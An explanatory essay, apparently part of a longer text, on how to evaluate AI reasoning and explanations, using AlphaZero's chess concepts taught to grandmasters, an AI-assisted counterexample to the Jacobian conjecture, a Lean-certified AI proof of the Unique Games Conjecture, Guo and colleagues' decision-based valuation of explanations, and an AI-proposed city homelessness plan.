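| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square, as most players would. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to attack a knight. If Black drives it away with a pawn, the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen, but the pawn's move has weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations. After solving none of the first four puzzles on this concept, the grandmaster solved two of the four new ones.

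An explanation of that first bishop move would have scored badly if judged by the textbook advice to develop pieces efficiently and not exchange a queen for less valuable pieces. But playing out the line shows that the move is sound.

The study is very small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5% of the time. With four puzzles per concept, one easier puzzle could raise a score by 25 percentage points. No comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers had made that comparison for the student networks. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may therefore have learned to look for surprising moves in general. Kramnik also co-wrote the earlier study by McGrath and colleagues, so he was already familiar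 with AlphaZero's style.

The answer key was AlphaZero's choice of move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. This is a better standard than agreement with people, because AlphaZero wins more games, but it isn't perfect. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero made a move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent the chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero had learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, so its training didn't reward leaving room for such mistakes. The grandmaster's approach is probably better against a person.

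Schut and colleagues found concepts that no list would have contained, but they had difficulty describing them. They describe one roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label will oversimplify. Their method also misses concepts that don't fit a single set of weights, and the teaching filter excludes any that the student network can't learn. Every concept the earlier probes found came with a name and a definition, but none was new.

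Teaching people a concept also doesn't prove that it is the reason for AlphaZero's moves. When the researchers strengthened some concepts inside the network, it solved more of the matching puzzles, which suggests that those concepts influence its choices. But those concepts came from puzzles that people had already sorted by theme. For the new concepts, the main evidence is that studying the examples helps players.

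### A counterexample that anyone can check

A game of chess can show that a move works against one opponent, while a mathematical proof has to cover every case. In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point, because nearby inputs have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

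The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and gives three others:

first = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

second = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

third = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, no two inputs would have the same output. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, for example, the third formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Someone given only the output can't tell which input produced it, so the map can't be reversed.

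In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains why an undirected search was unlikely to find this map. Its determinant could have had about 1,300 terms involving x, y or z, all of which must cancel. Each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so there are far more conditions than coefficients.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the map in a casual social media post, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026). Readers could do the algebra themselves, so they did not need to trust him or Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked it independently with the program Isabelle.

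People worked out a reason for the cancellation only afterwards. In Tao's version, the map is a disguised way of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three such multiplications, depending on which factor is the linear one, so three inputs share one output. As long as the linear factor's root is different from the other two, a small change can't swap it with either of them, so the map can still be reversed locally. Tao has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why the possible inputs form ordinary three-dimensional space.

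Tao's account explains why the counterexample works, but not how Fable found it. Fable may have used the same geometry or something quite different. If graders judged explanations of Fable's reasoning by whether they matched Tao's account, they would repeat the mistake of judging explanations of how a model adds 36 + 59 by whether they match the schoolbook method.

### A proof that experts found alien

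The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about problems with many constraints. Suppose every region of a map needs a colour, and each constraint links two regions so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each colour for one region and following the constraints from there. The conjecture is roughly that, with enough colours, it is extremely hard to distinguish a map on which 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from one on which no colouring satisfies more than 1%. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are.

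OpenAI released an AI-written proof of a conjecture on October 6, 2026. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, but that apparently nobody had yet understood it. He quoted messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which she called "alien craziness". A code here rewrites a message as a longer string whose validity can be tested by reading only a few symbols. Earlier work on the conjecture had used well-known codes.

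She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it. The citations were often irrelevant, and she had the model assemble basic claims about the construction from different parts of the text. Graders using a rubric that penalizes hard-to-check steps would have given many of the proof's steps low marks. Rejecting the proof for being strange would be mechanistic chauvinism, and the certificate means nobody has to judge it by how it reads.

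### What a proof checker establishes

Lean requires both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Starting from a few axioms, it checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Predicting what readers would find convincing would not help a human simulator pass this check. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, describes how Lean also lets people divide a problem into small parts, check each part, and put them back together with confidence that every piece is correct.

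People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the claim they meant to prove, because checking the proof's steps doesn't establish this. Suppose someone formalising the Jacobian counterexample required the determinant to be −2 at one point instead of everywhere. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, but the statement wouldn't disprove the conjecture. People can catch such errors by reading the definitions and the final statement, which is usually much easier than following the whole proof.

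A certificate covers only the formal proof, so the accompanying paper can still be confusing or cite the wrong work. Many of the results OpenAI released had no certificate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of those results "could have issues". The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 others, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

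A certificate also doesn't explain why the proof works. Moshkovitz suspects there may be another proof using a more natural code, and she would still learn something from it even though the conjecture is settled. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof can use the result but not the main idea, which mathematicians can often use on the next problem.

The certificate also doesn't show how the model found the proof. The model might have discarded hundreds of ideas, adapted a method from another field or worked backwards from the conclusion, and the certificate would be the same. So although proof checking tests a model's mathematics very well, it can't establish whether an explanation of the model is accurate.

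### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

Most explanations can't be checked by Lean, but researchers can still test whether they help people make better decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to value an explanation in this way. Researchers first specify the possible facts, the available choices and how good each choice is for each fact. They then calculate three measures:

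- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about each case than with only the overall odds. It is a ceiling on what any explanation could add.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that improvement which people's own decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is how much better people actually do when they see the explanation, ideally in a randomised experiment.

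In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. With no other information, testing everyone scores 40 and testing nobody scores 50, so the ideal decision-maker tests nobody. The other results in the table are also invented.

| Decision-maker | Patients tested | With the disease | Total score |
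|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, knowing only the odds | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 40 | 26 | 26 + 30 = 56 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 44 | 30 | 30 + 28 = 58 |
| Ideal, using all the information in the scans | 50 | 36 | 36 + 25 = 61 |

The theoretic value is 61 − 50 = 11 points, the human-complementary value is 61 − 56 = 5, and the behavioural value is 58 − 56 = 2. The explanation therefore helped the doctors gain 2 of the 5 points available to them. Without knowing the ceiling, a reader couldn't tell whether a gain of 2 was poor or nearly perfect.

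These measures can identify tasks where explanations add little. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements had missed and barely changed accuracy. Researchers could have learned this from a small pilot without explanations.

Another experiment in their analysis shows why a useful explanation may not be faithful. People tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and some saw highlights on the words that LIME, the word-deletion method, rated as important to the model. These highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Random highlights carry no information about the model's reasons, but they may have helped by making people read more carefully or rely more on the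 model. Relying on the model would have helped because people were poor at spotting fake reviews by themselves.

A faithful explanation can also be useless for a particular decision. A heat map highlighting the snow behind a husky may not help someone identify the dog in a photograph, although the model's developer would want to see it. Researchers who want to reward faithfulness can therefore test people on a decision that depends on it, such as predicting the effects of edits, as in the CHIVE tests. People might still predict well for reasons unrelated to the explanation, so the experiment needs random explanations for comparison.

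### Judging a policy plan

Suppose a city asks an AI model for a plan to reduce homelessness, and the model recommends something no official would have thought of. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are easier to check there than in science or medicine, and a policy plan is probably even harder to check. The framework from Guo and colleagues requires a fact that would settle which choice was right. For the city, that fact is whether homelessness would be lower in five years with the plan than without it, but the city can observe only one of those outcomes.

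People will also disagree about what counts as success. One official may care most about the number of people sleeping outside, and another about the cost or the effect on rents. Guo and colleagues suggest testing an explanation against several possible goals when the right one is unclear. This can show whether a conclusion depends on one official's priorities, but it doesn't supply the missing outcome. The drawn endgame had the same problem on a small scale, since the best move depended on whether the aim was to play perfectly or to beat a person.

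The city can still check parts of the plan without judging whether the reasoning is familiar. A program can verify the budget, a lawyer can check whether the city has the necessary powers, and officials can compare the model's dated predictions, such as how many landlords will join in the first six months, with what happens. If the plan can work on a small scale, the city can try it in randomly chosen districts and compare them with the rest. Officials can also test the model's advice on past decisions whose results are known, although the model may only be reproducing those results if they were in its training data.

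Lean can check each part of a proof and then check that the parts together prove the theorem. Officials have no similar way to check that a plan will work as a whole, even when it has a sound budget, a legal basis and accurate early predictions. They have to judge this themselves, and a familiar argument can easily seem stronger to them than an unfamiliar one.
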